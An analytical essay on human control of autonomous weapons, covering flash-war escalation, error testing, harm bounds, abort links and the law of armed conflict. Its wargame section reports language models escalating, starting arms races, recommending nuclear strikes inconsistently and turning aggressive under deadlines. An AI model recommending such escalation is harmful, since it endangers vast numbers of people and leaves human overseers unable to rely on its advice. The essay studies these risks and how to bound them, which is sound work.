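Records would be better evidence. Each weapon could store a digitally signed approval for every attack, and inspectors could compare a sample of these records with known strikes. Armies would resist because the records would reveal their tactics. A drone that explodes also usually destroys its own copy. A signature shows that somebody approved the attack, but not that they had time to think. Inspectors could roughly estimate that time from staffing. If an army makes 6,000 drone attacks a day and has five approvers who each work eight hours, they can spend an average of at most 24 seconds on each attack.

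Inspectors can sometimes tell from a weapon's equipment whether a human could approve an attack after launch. A drone with no radio receiver or cable, for example, can't receive that approval. Inspectors can also measure fuel tanks and count warheads, so states may find it easier to agree on limits on such features than on a rule about human approval.

### When two fast systems meet

The competitive argument is that speed gives an advantage to whoever has it. The opposing argument is that two fast systems may react to each other before either side's leaders can intervene. Escalation is *accidental* if it starts with something nobody intended, such as a malfunction, and *inadvertent* if it starts with a deliberate act that the other side finds more hostile than the side that took it expected. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the worry that AI will lead to "flash wars".

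Armed drones on both sides of a disputed border could escalate a conflict by accident. Suppose each side's drones answer every strike they detect with an average of 1.2 strikes within 30 seconds, and one drone fires by mistake. After twenty rounds of retaliation, which would take at most ten minutes, the two sides would have carried out about 225 strikes, possibly before their ministers had received a first briefing.

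If only one side has a human approver, who refuses half of its retaliatory strikes, that side's average response falls to 0.6 strikes for each strike it receives. Two successive responses then multiply the number of strikes by 0.72 instead of 1.44, and the exchange ends after about six or eight strikes in all, depending on whose drone made the mistake. A state that keeps human approval when its rival removes it may therefore still make both states safer, a possibility that is missing from the competitive argument.

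The result assumes that the weapons strike the enemy in return. A ship's gun that destroys an incoming missile gives the enemy nothing new to retaliate against, so two fleets whose guns shoot down missiles automatically would not start a flash war. The danger comes from automatic weapons that strike the other side's territory, bases or crews.

A recent accident shows how such an exchange could begin. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was considering the theory that the drones, aimed at a Russian oil facility, had locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, perhaps after jamming disrupted them. Officials treated the strike as an accident by a friendly country, but a system programmed to retaliate automatically against the source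 of any attack would not have distinguished it from a deliberate strike by an enemy.

People often compare this danger to crashes in automated trading. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares was down about 9 per cent at its lowest, with more than half of the fall coming within about five minutes. Trading programs were selling because prices were falling, which made them fall further. Prices began to recover after a Chicago exchange halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds.

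The comparison shows that programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, but war differs from trading in ways that make it both more and less dangerous. No authority can halt two armies the way an exchange can halt trading. Deaths are also irreversible, while exchanges cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades that day. And an enemy may try to provoke a system's mistakes. But a trading program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, while a drone has to fly to its target and explodes only once. An army with 200 loaded drones can't make 10,000 strikes, however fast its software is. A flash war would probably begin more slowly than a flash crash, and the worst of it might come from what angry leaders decided afterwards.

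### Wargames with people and with language models

The American research institute RAND tested the idea in a wargame with human players, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal their resolve, which is a risky way to communicate if the other side can't see the setting. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. The study was exploratory, so it shows that experienced people find such escalation plausible but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

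Later experiments replaced the players with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These experiments are more relevant to software that advises generals or plans strikes than to a drone choosing which tank to attack.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight imaginary countries, all run by the same language model, interacted for 14 days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and most escalated even when the simulation began without conflict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues caution that the details of their instructions to the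 models probably affected the results. No human had to approve the countries' actions, so the experiment didn't test how much human approval would have helped.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful starting scenario with one small model and tried to reduce its escalation. Asking the model to write some thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76 (57 per cent). Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models are premature. Their result shows that the escalation found earlier is not a fixed property of language models, but they tested only one model and didn't measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their goals. It is a little worrying that so much depends on fewer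 than 50 words of instructions, because a hurried or aggressive officer could leave them out.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Both sides chose their moves at the same time. The simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme move it had chosen.

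GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It was so restrained in games without one that it lost all of them to the other models. When there was a deadline, it won 75 per cent of its games, and the median of its most extreme moves rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. An army that tested such a model only without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it behaves under time pressure.

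One or both sides used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games, and no model made a concession. These results reflect the rules as much as the models, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the effects of deadlines and scenarios are hard to separate.

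*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) produced very different results from Payne's. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, with many variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but the models chose to threaten or use them in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. These were single multiple-choice questions with no opponent and no territory to win, which probably explains much of the difference.

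The models' inconsistency matters more for human approval than their average aggression. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, with the options reordered, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of a game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. An officer who sees one recommendation cannot tell whether the software would have given a different one a minute later, so a headquarters using such software should at least ask it several times. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, though, and human experts may also disagree with one another and with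 themselves.

### Why nuclear weapons are different

There is unusually wide support for the claim that a human must always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of that decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for such control in November 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026, the Trump administration reaffirmed the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop in a report for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

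Russia reported to the same conference that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. But it opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them.

The American promise covers the steps that inform a president's decision, while the US–Chinese statement mentions only the decision itself. A president who ordered a launch because software had mistaken sunlight for missiles would have complied with the US–Chinese statement. The Arms Control Association adds that the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

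Competition hasn't destroyed this consensus, even though nobody can verify it. The most likely reason is that nuclear states can hide missiles in submarines and retaliate after an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will ultimately depend on these second-strike forces. A state with them gains little by launching a few minutes sooner, so it is in the "small advantage" column of the game and can keep human approval whatever its rival does. Automation still has some appeal. Payne cites experiments suggesting that an automated nuclear threat may be more believable because humans have less control over it.

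Only some of the reasons for the nuclear rule apply to conventional weapons. Requiring human approval for a nuclear launch is almost no burden because leaders so rarely face that decision, whereas an army may make thousands of conventional attacks a day. A country with submarines at sea can wait for better information, but a frigate can't when a missile is approaching. One mistaken nuclear launch could also kill hundreds of thousands of people, far more than one mistaken drone strike.

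The danger of provoking a wider war also applies to conventional attacks, but to some much more than others. Another strike on a tank in the fourth year of a war is unlikely to widen it. The first shot in a border crisis, or a strike on a country that isn't yet fighting, might start a war. In those cases states have a reason to require human approval even if the weapon identifies its target perfectly, because the decision depends on how another government will react.

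The reasons for human control of nuclear weapons apply most fully to conventional attacks that could lead to nuclear war. If a radar-hunting Harpy destroyed a radar that a nuclear power used to detect incoming missiles, that country's leaders might think a nuclear attack was about to follow. The radar would have matched the Harpy's target profile, and only someone who knew what the radar was for would have had a reason to stop the attack.

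## How to bound the harm of a system that cannot be fully restricted

An engineer could have protected that warning radar by programming the Harpy never to attack radars that watch for nuclear missiles. But someone would have had to think of this beforehand, and the drone would have had to recognise such a radar. Fully restricting a weapon requires a complete list of what it must not do and software that follows the list in every situation. Nobody can guarantee either for a weapon that searches for its own targets, but armies can still limit the damage it does when the restrictions fail.

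### Why restrictions fail

A weapon can face too many situations to list. If twenty yes-or-no facts affect whether a strike is right, such as whether it is foggy or whether the crew has surrendered, they can combine in more than a million ways. Thirty such facts can combine in more than a billion. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that when eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed what the software would do there, even though everyone knew the date line existed.

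Ordinary coding errors also survive testing. Scharre cites a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code for some very carefully tested software. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at that rate it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors.

Software that learns from examples also makes mistakes that no person would make. In one experiment that Scharre describes, neural networks generally identified objects as well as people did, but they also identified certain patterns of static and wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Requiring 99 per cent confidence before a weapon could fire would not have prevented these mistakes.

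Enemies look for such mistakes. The Pentagon's 2012 list of possible causes of failure, quoted by FAS, includes false signals and cyber attacks through a weapon's suppliers. By ending the list with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", the Pentagon admitted that nobody can complete it. An operator might correct some of these failures, but only while the link to the weapon works.

### Expected harm and the hard bound

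Scharre measures a weapon's risk by the chance that it fails and the damage it could do before humans regain control. A simple formula captures most of this:

expected harm = *r* × *p* × *h* × *T*

Here *r* is the number of attacks per hour, *p* the chance that a given attack is wrong, *h* the average harm of a wrong attack, and *T* the number of hours until someone stops the weapon or its mission ends.

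Suppose a drone carries 20 small missiles and makes four attacks an hour for five hours. If 1 per cent of its attacks are wrong and each wrong attack kills two people on average, the expected harm is 4 × 0.01 × 2 × 5, or 0.4 deaths. Now suppose a fault raises the error rate to 50 per cent. The expected harm is then one death if the operators stop the drone after 15 minutes, and 20 deaths if they can't stop it.

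The formula can underestimate harm if its terms rise together. Imagine that a drone makes half its attacks in the desert, where 1 per cent are wrong and each wrong attack kills one person. It makes the other half in towns, where 5 per cent are wrong and each wrong attack kills five. The true average is 0.13 deaths per attack. Multiplying the average error rate, 3 per cent, by the average harm, three deaths, gives 0.09, which is almost a third too low.

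A *hard bound* is a limit on harm that holds however the software behaves. The simplest is the number of munitions times the most harm each could do. If each of the drone's 20 missiles could kill at most ten people, the drone can't kill more than 200 on one flight. That is far above the expected harm, but it doesn't depend on *p*, which is the hardest number to estimate.

The most harm a munition can do depends on what it hits as well as on its explosive. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that the Russian drone at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station missed the propane tanks and hit a wall. If it had hit the tanks, even a small warhead might have set off a much larger explosion. A bound calculated for open ground is therefore too low beside a fuel depot or a dam.

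Two weapons can have the same hard bound but different expected harm. Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that an aircrew fires at a known or likely radar. Each can destroy one radar, but the HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and the Harpy for more than two and a half hours. A Harpy that mistook friendly radars for enemy ones would therefore have over thirty times as long to find one. A reusable drone with several missiles could then attack more. If a human had to approve each shot, the operators could stop after the first mistake, even if they had failed to prevent it.

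### One fault in forty drones

Suppose an army launches 40 drones with one warhead each, and each has a 2 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target. The average number of wrong strikes is 0.8, whether the drones err independently, perhaps because mud has covered one camera, or all together because they run the same faulty software. But independent errors would rarely cause more than three wrong strikes, while the shared fault would cause 40 at once.

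| | Independent errors | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong strikes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of no wrong strikes | 45% | 98% |
| Chance of five or more | About 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance of all 40 | Practically zero | 2% |

The shared fault is also harder to discover, because most missions go perfectly. An army has a two in three chance of flying 20 missions without a wrong strike, and could easily conclude that its drones are reliable. On the next mission, all 40 drones might attack a friendly column. A fault of this kind made all eight F-22s fail at the same time.

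*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) defends human judgment but acknowledges that soldiers shoot the wrong people too. Scharre argues that people differ enough that thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. That is right about misjudgments in the field, but people who rely on the same doctrine or outdated record can also make the same mistake. The Patriot crews, for example, had all learned to trust their system.

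An army could divide the 40 drones into four groups of ten and give each group separately written software. If each version has an independent 2 per cent chance of a fault, the chance that all 40 drones fail drops to about one in six million. But the chance that at least one group fails rises to nearly 8 per cent, and the average number of wrong strikes is still 0.8. Dividing the drones helps less if the four versions were trained on the same photographs, since they may then make the same mistakes.

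Sending five drones first and waiting to see what they hit also lowers the average. If they attack the wrong targets, the army can keep the other 35 on the ground. But the delay warns the enemy, and the method works only if someone can see the results.

### What testing can show

If a weapon attacks wrongly with probability *p*, its chance of making no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. An army that sees no errors in *n* trials can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. The statistician Hanley set out this "rule of three" in 1983. The medical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

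By this rule, 300 trials without an error support the claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error, or more than four years at 20 a day. If one trial produces an error, the army needs about 47,000 in total to support the same claim.

Weapons makers often advertise much smaller trials. *New Swedish interceptor takes aim at Russia's jet-powered Geran drones* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that the K200, an autonomous interceptor from Nordic Air Defence, has hit nine out of ten targets in testing, so its true hit rate could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. The hit rate also doesn't measure how often the interceptor would attack the wrong target. To find out whether it would attack an air ambulance, testers have to fly something like an air ambulance past it.

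Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, though Scharre points out that officials would probably regard it as safe. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units in 2003 had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. At that error rate, three million opportunities would mean 300 attacks on friendly aircraft.

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose an army flies ten trials a day for 30 days, and the weather makes all of a day's trials succeed or fail together. The army then has 30 independent results instead of 300, and can claim only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, address a related problem by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

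The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor starts out 80 per cent confident in a driverless vehicle's reliability. In a new setting, 200 failure-free scenarios raise this confidence to about 84 per cent. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raise it to about 90 per cent, but further evidence from the old setting then adds very little. The U.S. Department of Defense accepts the general principle, since it requires a new senior review if an autonomous weapon's algorithms, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

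Unlike vehicle testers, weapon testers have to account for an enemy who looks for weaknesses. An enemy who finds a decoy that works will use it every day, so a situation that came up once in 10,000 trials, or never, can become the most common one the weapon meets. No number of trials before the war can rule this out.

Poor records weaken the evidence further. A log might show ten failures in 10,000 decisions without showing whether the weapon ignored ten tanks or attacked ten buses. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. They also point out that if a car brakes and nothing happens, this doesn't prove it needed to brake. Similarly, if a supervisor aborts a strike, nobody may ever learn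 whether it would have been wrong.

Testers can combine trials with what they already know about similar weapons. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that such knowledge is especially valuable when no failures have occurred, and that relying on upper bounds on the failure rate to be cautious can backfire. But someone has to choose the starting belief. Scharre recalls that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 and its managers at about 1 in 100,000. For anyone who started from the managers' figure, 300 safe flights would barely have changed the estimate.

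One compromise is to ask the assessor only for a partial belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to driverless vehicles, using the least favourable assumptions that fit the stated belief. For a weapon, the assessor should come from outside the company that sells it.

### Limits on place, time, targets and ammunition

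An *area limit* forbids attacks outside a zone that humans have drawn. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a January 2026 test on a Swedish range, in which a small drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The software chose the target within limits that people had set.

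This kind of limit works only if the drone can determine its position correctly. An enemy who transmits false navigation signals could lead it to attack a village far outside the zone while its software detects no violation. The battery sets a cruder but hard limit. Suppose the zone has a radius of 2 kilometres, and the battery lasts half an hour at 20 metres per second. The zone covers about 13 square kilometres, but the drone can fly 36 kilometres, so it could strike anywhere within about 4,100 square kilometres, an area more than 300 times as large as the zone.

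An area limit also does not protect people inside the zone. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the Ukrainian developer who described the 2024 test of ten autonomous drones said of the area they attacked, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

A *timer* disarms the weapon after a set period, which limits *T*. A commander may set it for too long, or civilians may arrive a minute after launch. An electronic clock can also fail or restart. Even without a timer, a drone comes down when its battery or fuel runs out, but if its warhead is still live, it can kill whoever picks it up.

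A *narrow target profile* lowers *p*, but it is probably the least dependable of these limits because it relies on the same sensors and software whose mistakes it is supposed to prevent. A weapon that attacks only one type of radar will ignore lorries and people. But an enemy could place a cheap transmitter that imitates the radar's signal beside the headquarters of the side that launched the weapon.

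*Limited ammunition* limits harm even when the software has failed completely, since an empty launcher can't fire. It doesn't affect which targets the weapon hits, so a drone with two missiles may fire both at a school. Ground crews can also reset the limit by reloading the drone before anyone discovers the mistake.

### Self-destructing mines

States have already agreed on numerical limits for some anti-personnel mines, which their users can't supervise. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, a treaty on landmines and booby traps, sets these limits for mines that aircraft or artillery scatter and for mines that soldiers lay outside fenced and guarded areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, for example when its battery runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than 1 in 1,000 may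 still work after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, at most 1,000 should fail to destroy themselves within a month, and at most 10 should still be live after four months. If 1,000 do fail, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them.

This is a good model for autonomous weapons, because the mine's battery runs down regardless of who is nearby, and the mine doesn't have to recognise a civilian or receive an order. Engineers can also test the standard directly. By the rule of three, a manufacturer that tests 30 mines and finds that all of them self-destruct in time can claim to meet the 10 per cent limit. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days takes about 3,000 mines. Tests of that size are manageable, though mines that have spent ten years in a damp store may do worse.

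The standard limits *T* but not *p*. During its first 30 days, a mine that complies will explode under a child as readily as under a soldier. *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II* contains both this treaty and the later one, which bans all anti-personnel mines, however soon they self-destruct. The states that joined the ban decided that limiting how long a mine stays active was not enough.

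The 1996 rules also have gaps. A state could postpone the standards for its older mines for up to nine years, and the Dutch government's treaty database records that Belarus did so in 2004. Scattered anti-vehicle mines must have self-destruct or similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". Armies may lay longer-lasting anti-personnel mines behind a guarded fence, but if the enemy captures the area, the army that laid them no longer has to guard or clear it.

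### Stopping a weapon and losing contact with it

An *abort link* lets a human call off further attacks. It reduces *T* to the time people need to notice a fault, understand it and send the order. Noticing can take a long time. Scharre recounts that when the American nuclear plant at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, its operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open, because the valve's indicator light had also failed. If a weapon fires all its missiles in two minutes, even an attentive operator may be too late. Some weapons have no abort link. Staples reports that Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage of the Zaporizhzhia drone.

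A communications link can also transmit the wrong order. During an American test in June 2025, a boat was towing a drone boat out to sea with the drone's autonomous mode switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the drone's safety lock. The drone sped away while still tied to the towboat, capsized it, and then turned back towards the towboat's captain in the water. Another captain steered a boat between them, and a third boat pulled the first captain out. The incident lasted three minutes, and the towboat had no way to take control of the drone. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands. The Isegoria blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes this account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

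A physical switch is safer than a software lock because no radio message can move it. A warship's crew can walk to a faulty gun and disable it by hand. Once a drone has taken off, its operators depend on a radio signal to disable it, and on software that may itself be faulty.

Scharre thinks it would be strange for engineers to leave out the link to stop hackers from using it. Hackers could still infect the weapon during maintenance, perhaps through a memory stick, and without the link nobody could regain control of it.

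Designers must also decide what a weapon may attack after it loses contact. Scharre calls a weapon *fail-safe* if it attacks only targets that humans have already approved, *fail-dangerous* if it may also use limited force to defend itself, and *fail-deadly* if it may attack new targets. Heavy jamming makes the fail-deadly setting tempting, but it also means the weapon can keep attacking when operators can't stop it.

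Even stopping can be dangerous. The newspaper Dawn reported that during a US Navy test in July 2025, a drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat smashed into its side and vaulted over the deck. A drone aircraft has fewer safe ways to stop than a boat. If it shuts down over a town, it falls on the town, and if it flies home, the enemy can follow it to its base.

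### Independent checks on firing

Another safeguard is to require a check independent of the targeting software before a weapon can fire. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, uses two such checks. The software marks a no-fire sector around every friendly aircraft. An operator then verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before authorising the shot. Scharre considers this combination close to ideal, because software tracks aircraft more precisely than people, who cope better with surprises.

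Suppose the software misses 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft in the line of fire, and the operator misses 1 in 10. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. But if the operator watches a screen that shows only what the software has detected, the operator misses every aircraft the software misses, and the combined rate stays at 1 in 1,000. Similarly, the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had 13 back-up generators, but a single tsunami in 2011 disabled 12 of them because they all stood on low ground.

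Salako and Muhammad describe a similar arrangement for driverless cars, in which a "doer" plans the car's movements, a "checker" can reject the plan, and a "fallback" takes over and brings the car to a low-risk state. In a weapon, the checker should have its own sensor and its own switch in the firing circuit, and it should be able to prevent a shot but never to order one.

The fallback is simpler for an attacking drone than for a car, since a car can't safely stop dead on a motorway, whereas a drone can usually hold its fire. Ship defences are harder. A checker that wrongly blocks 2 per cent of shots costs a drone a few targets, but it could cost a ship its crew. So the same check can be a cheap precaution for one weapon and a serious danger for another. (Whether a human can act as an independent check depends on the information, time and training discussed earlier.)

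### Fielding in stages

No army can run enough trials to cover a weapon's whole service life, but it can deploy a few weapons first and use their record to justify deploying more. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for airliners. An airliner might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million flights. The tests could never show that so many flights would be safe, but they only need to justify flying a small fleet for the first six months. Those months then provide evidence for the next six.

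An army can use the rule of three to judge how fast to expand its use of an autonomous weapon. After *n* attacks without an error, it can expect at most about 3*m*/*n* wrong attacks in the next *m*, as long as conditions stay the same. If it has 300 error-free trials and permits 30 more attacks, it can expect at most about 0.3 wrong ones. Adding a tenth to the total at each stage, it would need 49 stages to get from 300 error-free attacks to 30,000. Doubling the total each time would take only seven stages, but would raise the limit on expected errors from 0.3 to three per stage.

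Staged fielding fails if nobody investigates the strikes, because the army will then count unnoticed wrong attacks as clean ones. A software update or a new enemy decoy can also make the record irrelevant, and an army that is losing a war will not wait to complete 49 stages.

Sustained safety work can succeed in peacetime. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It then began a programme that imposed strict checks on design, materials and construction. In 2003 an admiral told Congress that the Navy had since lost only one submarine, which had not been certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply the same discipline to all their autonomous weapons. He notes that Russia's submarines have had far more accidents, and that other parts of the American military don't necessarily have the same habits.

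### What stays unbounded

The number of munitions a weapon carries doesn't limit the political consequences of a strike. One missile that sinks a neutral country's patrol boat might kill 12 sailors and start a war that kills thousands. Scharre is especially worried about armed drones that patrol during a crisis, because a commander who sends out an autonomous one may also be delegating the decision to start the fighting. Commanders can make a disastrous strike less likely by keeping such drones unarmed or away from disputed borders, but this doesn't limit the damage if one happens.

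Some political harm doesn't require a strike. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* warns that small, stealthy drones and swarms could make surprise attacks easier, and that they would be destabilising if a government merely believed they threatened its nuclear forces. Limiting each drone's ammunition would not reassure that government if it thought there were enough drones to threaten those forces anyway.

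The hard bound is almost useless when an army deploys weapons in large numbers. If 100,000 drones each carry one warhead that could kill three people, the bound is still 300,000 deaths. The drones could all fail together, because an army might install the same faulty update in all of them at once. Scharre therefore recommends assessing the combined damage that all weapons of one type could do in such a failure. An army can reduce this potential damage by sending updates to a few hundred drones first and storing most of the others without warheads.

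The harm from general-purpose AI that plans attacks with many weapons is even harder to bound. Suppose it directs 40 drones, each limited to one warhead, a small area and a short timer. Every drone could stay within its limits while together they destroyed the 40 transformers that power a city's hospitals and water pumps. Most of the deaths would come in the following weeks, and a calculation based on the size of the warheads would not include them. If the software can also request more drones or wider areas, the number of munitions is not a fixed limit either.

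A partial remedy is to keep the limits outside the planning software's control. A separate system could issue a set number of firing permissions each day, which only humans could increase. That would bound the number of strikes, but not what they did in combination, so someone would still have to judge the whole plan. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may already move too fast for such checks, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. (Bills that would make some of these limits compulsory belong to the comparison of rules.)

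## What current law and policy require

Commanders can choose to cap a drone's ammunition or check each of its strikes, but whether they must do so depends on the law of armed conflict and their government's policy. Neither plainly requires a human to approve every attack, so the legal argument is about whether other duties imply that requirement.

### Approval and the law of armed conflict

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, contains the duties of proportionality and precaution. (The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as custom.) The case for finding an approval rule in these duties runs roughly as follows:

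1. A human must judge whether the civilian harm expected from an attack would be excessive.
2. That judgment depends on facts about the particular target, such as who is near it.
3. If a weapon finds its own targets, nobody knows those facts until it has found one.
4. So a human must make the judgment at that point, which amounts to approving the attack.

American diplomats argue that existing law already requires human judgment for distinction, proportionality and precautions, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). But they oppose any fixed standard for how closely a human must be involved, and they count a commander's choice of mission limits as part of the human role. On this view, the commander can make the required judgment at launch.

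A commander who sends a drone to attack one type of radar in an empty desert plainly knows enough about every strike it could make. The case is harder when a drone searches 20 square kilometres of farmland for a missile launcher. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the launcher is in open fields, where a strike would kill no civilians; an 8 per cent chance that it is beside a farmhouse, where a strike would kill two; and a 2 per cent chance that it is in a schoolyard, where a strike would kill 60. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 60, or about 1.4.

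Suppose also that destroying the launcher would justify up to five civilian deaths, although the law gives no such number. The mission is lawful if judged by the average, even though the commander has authorised a possible strike on a schoolyard that no reasonable officer would approve. The ICRC reads the law as requiring every strike the weapon might carry out to be lawful, which rules out the mission unless the commander can exclude the school.

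Commanders average whenever they fire at a building without knowing who is inside, so averaging is not absurd, but they do it because they can't find out. The drone's camera will remove that uncertainty before the strike by showing the schoolyard. If the link works and there is time, having a human look is a feasible precaution, and the law requires feasible precautions. If jamming has cut the link, it isn't feasible, and the commander has to rely on tighter limits or call off the mission. So the law probably requires something close to approval for some attacks, depending on the circumstances, but not for every weapon.

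The duty to cancel an attack is also ambiguous. It applies if it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, but the treaty doesn't specify to whom. This could mean that somebody must watch the attack, or that the duty covers only what somebody happens to learn. The first reading seems better where watching is practicable, since otherwise an army could escape the duty by choosing not to watch.

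Lawyers must also decide whether forty drone strikes are one attack or forty. The protocol doesn't settle this, since it defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that it would assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole and not of its isolated parts. A commander who is allowed to treat a swarm's whole mission as one attack needs to weigh harm against advantage only once. But the protocol forbids bombardments that treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. This rule is a serious obstacle to sending a swarm after "any military vehicle" in a city based on one judgment, but much less of an obstacle in the desert.

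Having a human approve each strike doesn't guarantee that anyone weighs the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage. The Lieber Institute cites reports that the Israeli military, using the AI targeting system Lavender in Gaza, allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking target. An officer who checks a strike against a preset limit is applying someone else's earlier judgment, much like an autonomous drone programmed with that limit.

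### The public conscience

Campaigners also appeal to a broader rule, the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. It keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. They argue that if the public conscience rejects machines that kill by themselves, those machines are already unlawful.

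Opinion polls give this some support. In a late 2020 Ipsos poll across 28 countries, about three in five people opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. But they probably weren't picturing a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, so the result doesn't show that they want a sailor to approve every shot. In a 2016 survey experiment, Horowitz also found that Americans became more favourable to the weapons if they learned that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Because the public conscience can change with news about a rival, it is a poor basis for a permanent rule.

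The Martens clause has a modest record as a source of prohibitions. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but found no comprehensive ban on those weapons. The clause gives states a good reason to negotiate a rule on autonomous weapons, but it is weak evidence that one already exists.

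### What the American directive requires

American policy is more detailed than the treaties. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets a loose standard of appropriate human judgment and also requires that operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off.

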